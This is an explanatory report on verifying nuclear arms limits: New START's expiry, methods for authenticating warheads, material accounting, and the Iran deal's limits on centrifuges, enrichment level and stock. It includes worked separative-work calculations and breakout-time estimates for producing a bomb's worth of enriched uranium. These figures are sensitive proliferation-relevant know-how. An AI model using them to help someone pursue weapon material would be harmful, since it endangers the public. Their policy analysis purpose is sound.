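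In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but the United States gave no formal reply. New START expired on 5 February 2026, and Trump wrote that day that experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of extending the old one, according to Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. On 12 February Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did.

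### How quickly the numbers could grow

Without the treaty, the difference between how many warheads a force has loaded and how many it could carry matters more. All 400 deployed American land-based missiles carry one warhead, but about half could carry three. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that this force could double to 800 warheads, although the work would be slow and expensive. Submarine missiles carry four or five warheads on average and could hold eight. Filling them would leave commanders with fewer options for small attacks, so a more realistic increase is 400 to 500 warheads, added over many months as each submarine returned to port.

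New START counted each bomber as one warhead, which left out the weapons a country could add fastest. Up to 800 weapons are available for American bombers. Hundreds of these are stored at bomber bases, and crews could load them within days or weeks. The federation estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads on land-based missiles, 200 to 300 at sea and hundreds on bombers. If both countries loaded everything they could, each deployed arsenal could nearly double, though the federation considers this highly unlikely.

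Some evidence suggests that Russia may already be above the old limit. Topwar's *Российский ядерный арсенал в 2026 году* (2026), a Russian summary of the annual estimate in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, gives about 892 warheads on land-based missiles and 704 on submarine missiles as of March 2026. The total of 1,596 is 46 above the limit before counting any bombers. But this is an outside estimate, and a 3% difference is too small to show that Russia has put more warheads on its missiles since the treaty expired.

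### Talks about talks

Trump wants any new agreement to include China, while Russia wants it to take British and French weapons into account. On 20 October 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the lack of a treaty extremely dangerous and urged that talks resume soon, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. The Chinese, Russian and US presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a statement published as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

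The declaration contains no limits and no steps towards them, so in early December the United States and Russia had no binding limits on their long-range weapons and no inspections to check their informal limits. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping, in his remarks, did not repeat the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China negotiates, a possible change in China's position. But Trump said that China was still asking him to give up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing".

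Researchers at the Federation of American Scientists doubt that any of the three countries will admit the others' inspectors soon. One of these researchers and Igor Morić of Princeton University have proposed an agreement based on "Cooperative Technical Means", in which states would use national or commercial satellites to count each other's missile launchers and bombers. Such an agreement could work without on-site inspections, as the 1972 freeze did, but satellites could not show how many warheads each missile carried.

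## Why warheads themselves were not counted

New START's inspectors counted the warheads mounted on missiles, but no treaty has required the United States or Russia to declare the warheads they keep in storage. SIPRI estimated both countries' stocks for January 2025.

| Warheads | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 1,770 | 1,718 |
| In storage | 1,930 | 2,591 |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 1,477 | 1,150 |

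That makes about 10,600 warheads, compared with 2,969 in the last New START declarations, so the treaty covered a little over a quarter of them. SIPRI's deployed figures are higher than the treaty's partly because they include weapons kept at bomber bases. The stored warheads include most tactical weapons, which have shorter ranges and which no treaty limited, as well as spares for long-range missiles. The 10,600 total is an outside estimate. The United States last published the size of its stockpile, 3,748 without retired warheads, for September 2023, and Russia publishes no total.

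Governments settled for counting missiles partly because they assumed missiles and bombers were a good guide to how hard a country could strike. Warheads would also have been hard to count. They are small and can be stored almost anywhere, and inspectors cannot easily tell a real one from a decoy without learning how it is built. Neither country knows exactly how many the other has made, and neither can prove it has hidden none.

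### Finding a warhead from outside

A warhead fits in a lorry, so satellites cannot count warheads as they count silos. Warheads give off radiation, and in the 1980s a senior Soviet scientist claimed that detectors could pick it up from kilometres away. *Detecting Nuclear Warheads* (Fetter, Frolov and colleagues, 1990), a joint American and Soviet study, put the distance at tens of metres for an ordinary unshielded warhead.

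On 5 July 1989, American and Soviet scientists tested their detectors on a real weapon. The Soviet navy had left one nuclear-armed cruise missile aboard the cruiser Slava, anchored off Yalta in the Black Sea. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, sent a team with a germanium detector, which measures the energy of gamma rays precisely enough to identify the isotopes that emit them. Cochran (2011), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, recalls that a KGB officer stood over the team to enforce a ten-minute limit. The Americans slipped in some set-up and calibration periods and collected about 24 minutes of data.

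A detector on a Soviet cruiser's missile launch tube, about 70 cm from the centre of the warhead inside, recorded 393 gamma rays a second, compared with 36 on the empty tube next to it and 11 on the open deck. The gamma-ray energies showed that the tube contained uranium-235 and plutonium-239. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) estimates that the same equipment could have identified both from about four metres. Soviet helicopters carrying neutron detectors picked up the warhead from about 70 metres. Two of the seven experiments failed because a detector on a passing ship could not distinguish the warhead's radiation from the natural radioactivity of the cruiser's steel, and another on shore was too far away.

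All this was for a warhead that nobody was trying to hide. The tube had room for a thick layer of tungsten, which would have blocked the gamma rays, though inspectors could have discovered the shielding by passing gamma rays through the tube. Active detectors work better against concealment. They fire neutrons or gamma rays at an object and detect the neutrons that uranium or plutonium releases in response, but they also have to be close to the object. Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026) discusses the extreme case, a suspected warhead in a satellite, and describes how customs officers screened a container they had marked as high-risk and missed the uranium inside.

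Inspectors can therefore check a bunker or a ship they can walk up to, but they cannot search a country this way. The small size of warheads is a much greater problem for finding secret stores than for counting what is in declared ones.

### Telling a warhead from a decoy

If a treaty required each side to dismantle 500 warheads, one side might hand over 500 decoys and keep the real ones. According to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026), inspectors must therefore confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning what it is made of. The inspected country fears that an enemy would learn how its weapons work. Article I of the NPT also forbids the nuclear-weapon states from helping other countries make bombs, so they cannot show designs to international inspectors.

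The Black Sea data show how hard it is to know in advance what a measurement will reveal. Fetter and colleagues tried many models of the warhead, found that anything from 3 to 6 kg of plutonium could fit the data, and concluded that such short measurements could not reveal sensitive details. The Russian weapons laboratories disagreed. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California later looked for the best match in a library of American designs. Cochran was told that they had identified a two-stage weapon that drew much of its power from highly enriched uranium. He did not think this harmed Soviet security, but a host has to assume that a foreign laboratory will learn more from the data than an academic team did.

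An information barrier is meant to solve this problem. It is a closed system that takes the detector's readings, processes them out of sight and shows inspectors only a yes or a no. It can be used with two kinds of test:

- An attribute test checks whether an object has certain agreed properties, such as more than a set mass of plutonium.
- A template test checks whether an object matches a warhead already known to be genuine.

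A lump of plutonium could pass an attribute test without ever having been part of a weapon, though a host that cheated this way would still have to give up the plutonium.

The largest attempt to put attribute tests into practice was the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the IAEA ran from 1996 to 2002. It was meant to let inspectors monitor plutonium and highly enriched uranium from dismantled weapons while the material's shape was still secret. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the three parties considered four levels of ambition. The highest would have followed warheads from the moment they came off their missiles. The parties chose the second-lowest, under which inspectors would accept secret items without trying to establish that they were warheads or parts of warheads. Going further would have raised greater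 security concerns and required templates that the IAEA could trust.

The planned system would have checked whether a sealed container held plutonium, whether it had at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240 (typical of weapons), and whether the mass was above an agreed minimum. The working group accepted a looser standard than the IAEA uses for countries without nuclear weapons, and planned its sampling to detect a loss of about 1% of the monitored stock. In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium. A 1% loss from either country's 34 tonnes would be 340 kg, or more than 40 significant quantities. This is a reasonable standard for countries that already have thousands of warheads, since a few more would change little.

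Building equipment that both sides could trust was harder. The host country had to manufacture the system and certify that it leaked no secrets, but the IAEA had to be sure that the host had not rigged it to give a passing result. *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001) calls authenticating the equipment the agency's most challenging task. One partial solution was to test the system with unclassified plutonium samples, some of which should pass and some fail.

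By November 2001 the two countries were close to agreeing on a model treaty text. Shea blames the project's end on the new Bush and Putin administrations, and on a separate 2000 plutonium agreement that had drawn attention away from it. The working group concluded in its final report that no technical problem would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the inspections, although nobody had tested the system in an actual inspection. Scientists demonstrated a prototype in 2009. Shea and Rockwood argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the model agreement could still serve as a basis for new ones.

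Britain and Norway then rehearsed a warhead inspection. In June 2009, at a mock-up dismantlement site in Norway, Norwegians played a nuclear-armed state and a British team played inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. The countries swapped roles in 2010. The UK government (2010) reported that the 2009 exercise was the first field test of two information barriers they had designed together. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (United Kingdom and Norway, 2015) reports that their barrier could by then test whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold. The exercise followed a single imaginary warhead, which Hoibraten (2011) describes as the "easiest" task, so it gives little evidence about how to check hundreds.

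A separate American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011 was less encouraging. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that participants' confidence in the process was easily disrupted. This is a problem for inspectors who can see only a green or red light, because they have little else to rely on when something goes wrong.

### Comparing two warheads without measuring either

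In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a template test that would not need an information barrier, because the equipment would never record secret information. They borrowed from cryptography the zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone show that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

The host shines neutrons through a warhead onto a row of detectors. Each detector is a tube of gel containing droplets, some of which become visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. Dense parts of the warhead block more neutrons, so the bubbles would normally form a rough image of the inside. To prevent this, the host secretly exposes the detectors beforehand, so that each starts with as many bubbles as the warhead will prevent. Suppose an empty beam would make 1,200 bubbles, and at one position the warhead lets through enough neutrons for only 700. The host preloads that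 detector with 500, which brings the total to 1,200. If every item matches the template, the inspector sees about 1,200 everywhere and learns nothing about what is inside. If a decoy lets through enough for 850, the total is 1,350, well outside random variation.

A dishonest host could preload the detectors to match the decoys. To catch this, the inspector randomly decides which set of detectors goes with which item. Suppose there are one genuine template and nine decoys, and the host has prepared one true set of detectors and nine false ones. Every set will match its item only if the inspector happens to pair the true set with the template, a one in ten chance. If a mismatch has a 10% chance of going unnoticed, the host would escape detection 19% of the time, or less than 4% of the time if the inspector repeated the test with a new random pairing.

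Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested this at Princeton with small cubes of steel and aluminium in place of a warhead. They used seven detectors to compare one matching item and four altered ones with the original. The matching item gave a flat result. The test clearly rejected three altered items, in which cubes had been mirrored, added or removed. The result for the fourth, with one steel cube swapped for aluminium, was less clear, because random variation would produce a mismatch that large about 1.3% of the time. The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it showed that the principle works but not that the method would catch a skilled forgery of a warhead.

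Every template test also needs a genuine template, as *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) proposes that inspectors and hosts obtain one by choosing a nuclear weapon at random. A weapon taken from a working missile is very likely to be real, because a country would be unlikely to fill its missiles with decoys just in case of an inspection. Inspectors can be less confident about a weapon from storage, so the method is weakest for tactical and other stored weapons, which are the ones the treaties left out.

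Recent research has also returned to the problem of trusting the equipment. Modern chips have parts too small to check with X-rays, so a rigged chip in an information barrier could go undetected. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a barrier that replaces the chips with about 500 simple components, each large enough to examine. The device counts neutrons at only two agreed energies, one that uranium-235 absorbs strongly and one that it does not. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium standing in for a decoy, a difference of six standard deviations.

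The samples were thin plates, and the team has not yet tested plutonium or a decoy with the wrong shape. The result also relies on the two days when the neutron source was stable. Kowitt and colleagues note that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement with another. (For AI agreements, Baker recommends developing ways to check chips that do not expose their users' data.)

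### Old records and hidden stocks

Authenticating every warhead a country hands over would not show how many it has kept. One way to estimate that is to add up all the plutonium and enriched uranium the country has ever made and subtract what is now in known places. But the old records are poor. The United States reported in 1996 that it had about 2.8 tonnes less plutonium than its records since 1944 showed it should have. Most of the difference is probably measurement error and waste, but it would be enough for about 350 bombs at 8 kg each. Other countries would find Soviet production even harder to reconstruct.

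Uncertainty about the past matters more when the limit is low. If a country with 1,550 declared warheads, the most it was allowed, hid another 200, it would be 13% over the limit. If the limit were 200, the same hidden warheads would give it twice as many as it was allowed. Uncertainty about the past is therefore a weaker argument against a first cap on all warheads than against cuts to very low numbers.

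In 2005 a National Academies of Sciences report suggested that each side could give the other a full list of its warheads in a coded form that nobody could read or secretly change. The technique, called hashing, turns a record into a short string of characters that would change if anything in the record changed. Inspectors could later ask to see the entry for one bunker and check that it matched both the string and the bunker's contents. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes linking the entries for each warhead as it moves, updating them several times a day, and adding mathematical proofs that the totals stay within the treaty's limits.

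This would catch a country that moved warheads around to deceive inspectors, but not one that left 200 warheads off the list from the start. That country would still have to guard and maintain the hidden warheads without bringing them to a declared site. Most modern designs use tritium, a form of hydrogen that has to be replaced because half of it decays in about 12 years. A large hidden stock would therefore be risky to keep, though a small one could probably go unnoticed.

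### Whether a new treaty should cover every warhead

In 2020 the first Trump administration offered to extend New START briefly if Russia accepted a freeze on warheads and new verification measures. Russia rejected the offer, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A limit on all warheads would cover stored ones, which can go back on missiles and bombers, and Russia's tactical arsenal, which is larger than the American one and is left out of a treaty covering only long-range weapons. But if nobody could check compliance, the limit would constrain only the country that obeyed it.

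American officials used the second argument in 1989. After the Black Sea experiment, Cochran suggested to General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that both navies store their tactical warheads on shore. Powell replied that there was no effective way to verify this, and that reloading the weapons in a crisis might alarm the other side. In September and October 1991, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev each promised to take tactical nuclear weapons off their surface ships, with no treaty and no inspections, and both sides did so over the next two years or so. Relations were improving at the time and neither navy seems to have valued the weapons much, so this is weak evidence that an unverified limit would hold today.

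How hard verification is also depends on what the treaty requires. A country that must dismantle warheads has a reason to pass off decoys as real, so inspectors need to authenticate them, whereas a country under a cap has a reason to pass off real warheads as something else. Under a cap, inspectors could count every declared warhead container as one warhead, as New START counted re-entry vehicles whether or not they were nuclear. They would need radiation detectors only for objects the host said were not warheads, and an honest host would have no design to protect in those.

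The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), a group of more than 25 states with and without nuclear weapons, has worked on the harder task of verifying dismantlement. IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* concluded that monitoring by several countries should be possible, though tough challenges remain. That seems right for warheads a government agrees to present. A cap on all warheads could start sooner, with declarations and spot checks at known storage sites, but Russia and the United States would each have to let the other's inspectors into those sites, which neither has done under a treaty.

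## Materials that are used up and equipment that is used again

Inspectors could check a cap on warheads by counting sealed containers, because a stored warhead produces nothing. Counting works less well for machines that make something. If inspectors counted the same 10,000 centrifuges at an enrichment plant in January and December, they still wouldn't know whether the machines had stood idle, made reactor fuel or made enough uranium for a bomb.

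Reactor fuel and chemical precursors are consumables, which people use up or turn into something else. Inspectors can compare what came in, what went out and what is left, as they do in a nuclear material balance, and a shortfall suggests that somebody has used or removed the missing amount. Centrifuges are reusable, so all of them are still there after a year of unlawful work. Their output depends on how long they ran and what the operator fed into them, so inspectors need other evidence of what a machine did, such as meter readings from a pipe, camera footage or a sample of the product.

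The IAEA calls cheating with materials "diversion" and cheating with equipment "misuse". In *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), it found no sign of diversion of nuclear material, or of misuse of facilities and other items, in the three countries with older agreements that cover specific items. Its finding for countries with comprehensive agreements mentions diversion but not misuse, so any misuse would have to come under "undeclared nuclear material or activities".

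### Objects that fit neither group neatly

A reactor uses up uranium-235, but an enrichment plant only separates it from the other uranium. A tonne of natural uranium contains about 7.1 kg of uranium-235, and after enrichment the same 7.1 kg is divided between different cylinders. An operator who secretly enriched part of a declared stock to 90% could therefore report the correct totals for both uranium and uranium-235. Inspectors would have to measure the enrichment of individual cylinders to detect this.

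A missile is used up when it flies. A government can estimate another country's stock from the missiles that leave the factory, minus those fired in tests or destroyed. American inspectors at Votkinsk could watch missiles leave the factory, and radars tracked the tests. Launchers are reusable, but counting them worked fairly well because negotiators were worried about a surprise attack, in which a silo would probably fire only one missile. A centrifuge, by contrast, can keep enriching uranium throughout the period that concerns negotiators.

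Centrifuges eventually wear out, so over a long enough period they are also used up. Chemical reactors, the vessels in which companies mix and heat ingredients, last longer and are more adaptable. The same vessel could make a pesticide one month and a precursor for nerve gas the next. An inspector who counted vessels would learn how much the plant could make, but not which chemicals it had made.

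### How to calculate separative work

A centrifuge plant splits uranium into an enriched product and a depleted waste stream, called tails. Engineers measure the effort this takes in separative work units. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. The ratio is about 26 to one at 3.67% enrichment, four to one at 20%, and one to nine at 90%. By the time uranium is enriched enough for a power station, most of the uranium-238 has therefore been removed, and most of the work needed to reach 90% has been done.

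Measuring a machine by how much it raises the enrichment would be misleading, because the result depends on the gas inside. As Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* explains, a centrifuge filled with a single isotope separates nothing, although it runs exactly as it would with a mixture. The physicist Paul Dirac dealt with this problem in 1941 by assigning a value to each mixture. For a share x of uranium-235, the value of one kilogram is:

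V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

Separative work is the value of everything that comes out minus the value of what went in:

Separative work = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

P, T and F are the weights of the product, tails and feed in kilograms, and p, t and f are their shares of uranium-235. The calculation for one significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235, goes as follows if the product is 90% enriched, the feed is natural uranium (0.711%) and the tails contain 0.3%:

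1. The product weighs 25 ÷ 0.9 = 27.8 kg.
2. The feed must weigh P × (p − t) ÷ (f − t) = 27.8 × 0.897 ÷ 0.00411, or about 6,062 kg. This leaves about 6,035 kg of tails.
3. The values per kilogram are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed.
4. The separative work is 49 + 34,828 − 29,517, or about 5,360 units.

Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, does little work by modern standards. The Critical Threats Project (2012), part of the American Enterprise Institute think tank, assumed each machine did 0.9 units a year, roughly what Iran had achieved. At that rate, 5,060 machines would do 4,554 units a year and need about 14 months to make one significant quantity from natural uranium.

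The Federation of American Scientists points out in *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant* that an operator can finish sooner by feeding the uranium through faster and leaving more uranium-235 in the waste, or tails. With 0.4% left in the tails instead of 0.3%, the enrichment work falls to about 4,730 units and the time to twelve and a half months, but the plant needs 8 tonnes of uranium instead of 6.

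Starting with enriched uranium saves much more time. The table shows the same calculation for four starting materials. The last three rows assume that the tails are as rich as natural uranium.

| Starting material | Uranium needed | Separative work | Time with 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 6,062 kg | 5,360 units | 14 months |
| 3.67% enriched | 838 kg | 1,460 units | 4 months |
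| 20% enriched | 129 kg | 433 units | 5 weeks |
| 60% enriched | 42 kg | 114 units | 9 days |

Uranium enriched to 60% has already had about 98% of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) puts the share at over 90%, and the physicist Goldston puts it at 99% for Iran's stock. The estimates differ mostly because of different assumptions about the waste.

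These times are minimums, reached only if every machine runs perfectly and the operator loses no time rearranging the cascades, the linked groups of centrifuges through which the gas passes. They also depend on how much uranium a bomb needs. Lincy and Milhollin assume 20 kg of 90% uranium instead of 27.8 kg, which cuts the work of enriching it from natural uranium to about 4,000 units. The country would still have to turn the enriched gas into metal and build it into a weapon.

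### Why the Iran deal had three limits

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties to the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. American officials wanted a breakout time of at least a year. (Breakout time is how long a state would need, from what it openly holds, to make enough material for one weapon.) It follows from the separative work:

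Breakout time = (work needed − work already done on the stock) ÷ work the machines do in a year

Before the deal, Iran had many centrifuges and a large stock of enriched uranium. It had about 9,000 IR-1s running and another 9,000 installed but idle, according to the Washington Institute, a think tank. If each did one unit a year, the running machines would have needed six to seven months from natural uranium, or three months from Iran's stock of 3.5% uranium. All 18,000 would have needed about three months from natural uranium, or four to six weeks from the enriched stock.

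The technical limits are in *Annex I*, published by the EEAS:

- No more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges could enrich uranium, for 10 years.
- Iran could not enrich uranium above 3.67%, for 15 years.
- Iran could hold no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, or the equivalent in other forms, for 15 years.

Because fluorine makes up about a third of the gas by weight, 300 kg contains roughly 203 kg of uranium. Enriching that much to 3.67% takes about 945 units. The breakout time under the deal was therefore (5,360 − 945) ÷ 4,554, or just under a year. If an IR-1 produces anywhere from 0.75 to 1 unit a year, the breakout time ranges from about ten and a half to 14 months. Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) gives the official figure as at least one year, maintained for at least ten years, if Iran used its declared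 plants. An earlier edition notes that the agreement did not explicitly require any such timeline, which resulted only from the combined limits.

Leaving out any of the three limits would have greatly shortened the time Iran needed to make a bomb's worth of uranium. With 18,000 machines at 0.9 units each and the same small stock, Iran would have needed a little over three months. If the deal had limited the machines and the enrichment level but not the stock, the 5,060 machines could have lawfully made 838 kg of 3.67% uranium in about ten months, leaving Iran four months from a bomb's worth. If Iran could have kept its 300 kg of gas at 20% enrichment, it would have had more than enough material for one bomb and needed five weeks to enrich it further.

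The limit also had to name a type of centrifuge, because newer ones do much more work and an accurate count of machines would not have shown how much uranium Iran could enrich. Goldston calculates from IAEA data that a cascade of 175 IR-6 centrifuges does 912 units a year, or 5.2 per machine. If Iran had been free to choose the model, 5,060 IR-6s could have made a significant quantity from natural uranium in about two and a half months. Iran has also built a single IR-9, and Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* puts its capacity at 34 to 50 units a year.

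### How inspectors checked each limit

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that Iran got rid of 98% of its uranium stockpile and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, two-thirds of its total. The removed machines went into a hall at the Natanz enrichment site, where the IAEA monitored them continuously. Iran could take one out only to replace a failed machine of the same type, after the IAEA had confirmed the failure. The Center's *Fact Sheet* (2015) puts the number of machines left in place at 6,104. Of these, 1,044 were at the underground Fordow plant and could not enrich uranium.

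Counting the machines at Natanz could not rule out a secret centrifuge hall elsewhere, so inspectors also tracked the parts. Iran had to declare every rotor tube, the cylinder that spins inside a centrifuge, and every bellows, the flexible joint in a rotor. For 20 years inspectors could number and count these parts and monitor the equipment that made them. Iran could make new IR-1 centrifuges only if its stock of spares fell to 500, and then no faster than machines were failing.

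To check the enrichment level, the IAEA could install instruments that measured the uranium while the plant was running, and electronic seals that reported their status to inspectors. These showed how the operator was using the machines, which a count of the machines cannot show. Inspectors could also enter the relevant buildings at Natanz every day if they asked. Daily access mattered because a country racing for a bomb would most likely start between inspections, as the Critical Threats Project noted of earlier scenarios.

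Iran's stock of enriched uranium was easier to check because inspectors could use ordinary material accounting. Iran had to dilute any surplus to the level of natural uranium or sell it abroad in exchange for natural uranium. Fuel assemblies made in Iran were exempt from the limit only if a technical group agreed that nobody could readily turn them back into gas. For 25 years, inspectors could also follow all uranium ore concentrate to the conversion plant, to keep uranium from reaching a hidden enrichment plant.

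The agreement treated the plutonium route the same way. Iran agreed to fill the openings of the old reactor vessel at Arak with concrete and rebuild the reactor to a new design. According to the annex, the new core would contain about 850 g of plutonium-239, at 78% purity, after a cycle of about 250 days. That is about 1.1 kg of plutonium in all, so the reactor would need to run for about five years to make 8 kg. Iran would also send the spent fuel abroad, so the plutonium would not accumulate.

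### Breakout time after the American withdrawal

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. Lincy and Milhollin date Iran's first breaches to the summer of 2019, when it enriched uranium to 4.5% and then exceeded the 300 kg limit. In January 2020 Iran announced that it would no longer limit its centrifuges. It began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and 60% in April, and in June 2022 it removed the IAEA's monitoring equipment.

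The Carnegie Endowment (2021) thought that Iran could conceivably produce a weapon's worth of material in a few months. In March 2022 a State Department official put the time at as little as one week, and in May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency called it "probably less than one week", according to the Congressional Research Service.

By then, Iran had both more machines and richer uranium. Lincy and Milhollin estimate that its production plants could do about 47,000 units a year in May 2025, ten times the output of the 5,060 IR-1s. Iran also held 408.6 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. The table below separates the effects of the two changes under the same ideal conditions as before.

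| | 5,060 IR-1s | Machines of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stock allowed by the deal | 12 months | 5 weeks |
| Stock of 60% uranium | 9 days | 1 day |

The enriched uranium alone would have shortened the breakout time more than the new machines alone. Even if Iran had gone back to 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, it would have stayed within days of having enough material for a bomb until it gave up the uranium enriched to 60%. The one-day figure leaves out the time needed to reconfigure the plant, which helps explain why official estimates were longer.

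State Department officials estimated that returning to the deal would have lengthened Iran's breakout time, but to less than the full year, because Iranian engineers had learned to run better centrifuges. Inspectors can seal centrifuges and ship uranium abroad, but the Carnegie Endowment argued that nobody could erase this knowledge. Since the attacks of June 2025, inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's uranium stock or its centrifuges, so estimates of its current breakout time have little to support them.

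### The rate and the head start

Limits on equipment restrict how fast a country can make weapon material, and limits on material restrict how much of the work is already done when it starts. A country with few centrifuges can still be close to a bomb if it has a large stock of enriched uranium, and a country with no stock can be almost as close if it has enough centrifuges. If a treaty limits only one, its members can build up the other and shorten their breakout time, the time needed to make enough material for one bomb, without exceeding the limit.

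Lincy and Milhollin raise a serious objection to relying on breakout time at all. They point out that no country has ever diverted its declared material and raced to build a weapon, probably because inspectors would notice and the country would risk an attack. A country seems more likely to use a secret plant. They estimate that 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges, which are more powerful than the IR-1, would fit into about 3,000 square metres and could enrich enough natural uranium for one bomb in four months.

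As the objection says, a limit on declared machines does not stop a secret plant, but a limit on declared material makes such a plant less useful. If its builders could divert uranium already enriched to 20% or 60%, they would need days or weeks instead of months to make enough for a bomb. Inspections of declared sites may also be the reason there has been no open race for a bomb, in which case governments would be unwise to relax them. The 2015 deal was strongest where it both limited what Iran openly held and tracked the ore and rotor tubes that a secret plant would need.

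### A ban on producing weapon material

Governments have discussed a fissile material cut-off treaty since the 1990s without agreeing on a text. It would ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons from the day it took effect. States with larger stocks would keep their advantage unless negotiators added rules for existing material.

The head start is very large. The United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium, enough for 4,250 bombs at 8 kg each, and both planned to keep thousands of warheads. These stocks would barely shrink with time, because plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years and loses only about 0.14% in half a century. A country can also recover the metal from an old warhead and put it in a new one. Tritium, by contrast, decays quickly, so the stock of any country that stopped producing it would run down.

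Starting with production has practical advantages. Inspectors already know how to monitor enrichment and reprocessing plants in countries without nuclear weapons, and a closed plant is easier to check than a working one. Covering existing stocks would mean dealing with secret warhead parts and decades of poor records, the same difficulties that kept warheads themselves out of earlier treaties. Countries with large stocks also have an interest in leaving them out.

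Pakistan has blocked negotiations for years, arguing that a ban only on producing fissile material for weapons would preserve India's advantage. The argument is self-interested, but it is right that such a ban would leave existing stocks unequal. A ban would still be useful where production continues, because it would stop those stocks from growing. It would change little for the United States and Russia, which stopped making plutonium for weapons long ago.

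### Why the CWC did not count production plants

The negotiators of the CWC could have allowed each country a fixed number of chemical weapons plants, as SALT allowed a fixed number of silos. But a plant that can make ten tonnes of nerve agent a day would need only a little over four months to replace the 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria declared. A country that destroyed its stock but kept the plant would only delay its rearmament. A count could confirm that the plant was still the only one, but inspectors would have to watch it permanently to know whether it was running.

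Countries therefore had to destroy their plants or convert them to lawful work, and no country has needed a quota. Conversion is the weaker choice because the vessels and pipes may survive, so the convention requires that a converted plant be no easier to turn back into a weapons plant than any other peaceful facility. A country that keeps its equipment may install it again. The 2015 deal put Iran's IR-2m centrifuges into monitored storage, and in October 2020 Iran was again installing machines of that type at Natanz.

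The CWC limits both equipment and material for the small amounts of nerve and blister agents it still allows. Its cap on the size of reaction vessels keeps production slow, and its cap on national holdings stops the output from piling up.

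## What made some objects easier to verify than others

The table compares seven objects that treaties have regulated or left alone. An object is "needed for the danger" if a state without it could not do the harm that other countries fear.

| Object | Visible from afar | Countable | Needed for the danger | Civilian use | Secrets that inspection exposes | How states got round the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
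| Nuclear material | No | Exactly in sealed items, roughly in powders and liquids | Yes | Power reactors | Commercial processes, locations useful to an attacker | Iraq used uranium it had never declared |
| Scheduled chemicals | No | Partly, from company records | No, other poisons work too | Inks, plastics, pesticides | Recipes and customers | Soviet chemists developed unlisted agents, and Syria used chlorine |
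| Declared chemical plants | Buildings yes, products no | Yes | No, a hidden plant would do | Nearly all are civilian | Trade secrets | Syria left sites off its declaration |
| Launchers | Silos and submarines in port yes, mobile launchers only sometimes | Yes | For missiles, not for bombers | None | Few, if satellites do the counting | Both sides put more warheads on each missile |
| Deployed warheads | No | Yes, by sampling missiles | For a surprise attack | None | Little, if crews cover them | New START counted each bomber as one warhead |
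| Stored warheads | No | In principle, as sealed containers | Only for a later build-up | None | Warhead designs, storage sites | No treaty limited them |
| Centrifuges | No | Yes, but a count does not show output | Only for the uranium route | Reactor fuel | Machine designs | Iran built Natanz before it had to report it |

No single property explains which objects outsiders managed to check. Stored warheads have no civilian use and come in separate units, yet no inspector has counted them under a treaty. The IAEA keeps track of nuclear material in most countries, even though the material is used in a large civilian industry and is not visible to satellites.

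### Distinguishability and integration

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies dual-use technology on two scales. Scholars often make only a yes-or-no distinction, which puts a lorry and a centrifuge in the same group.

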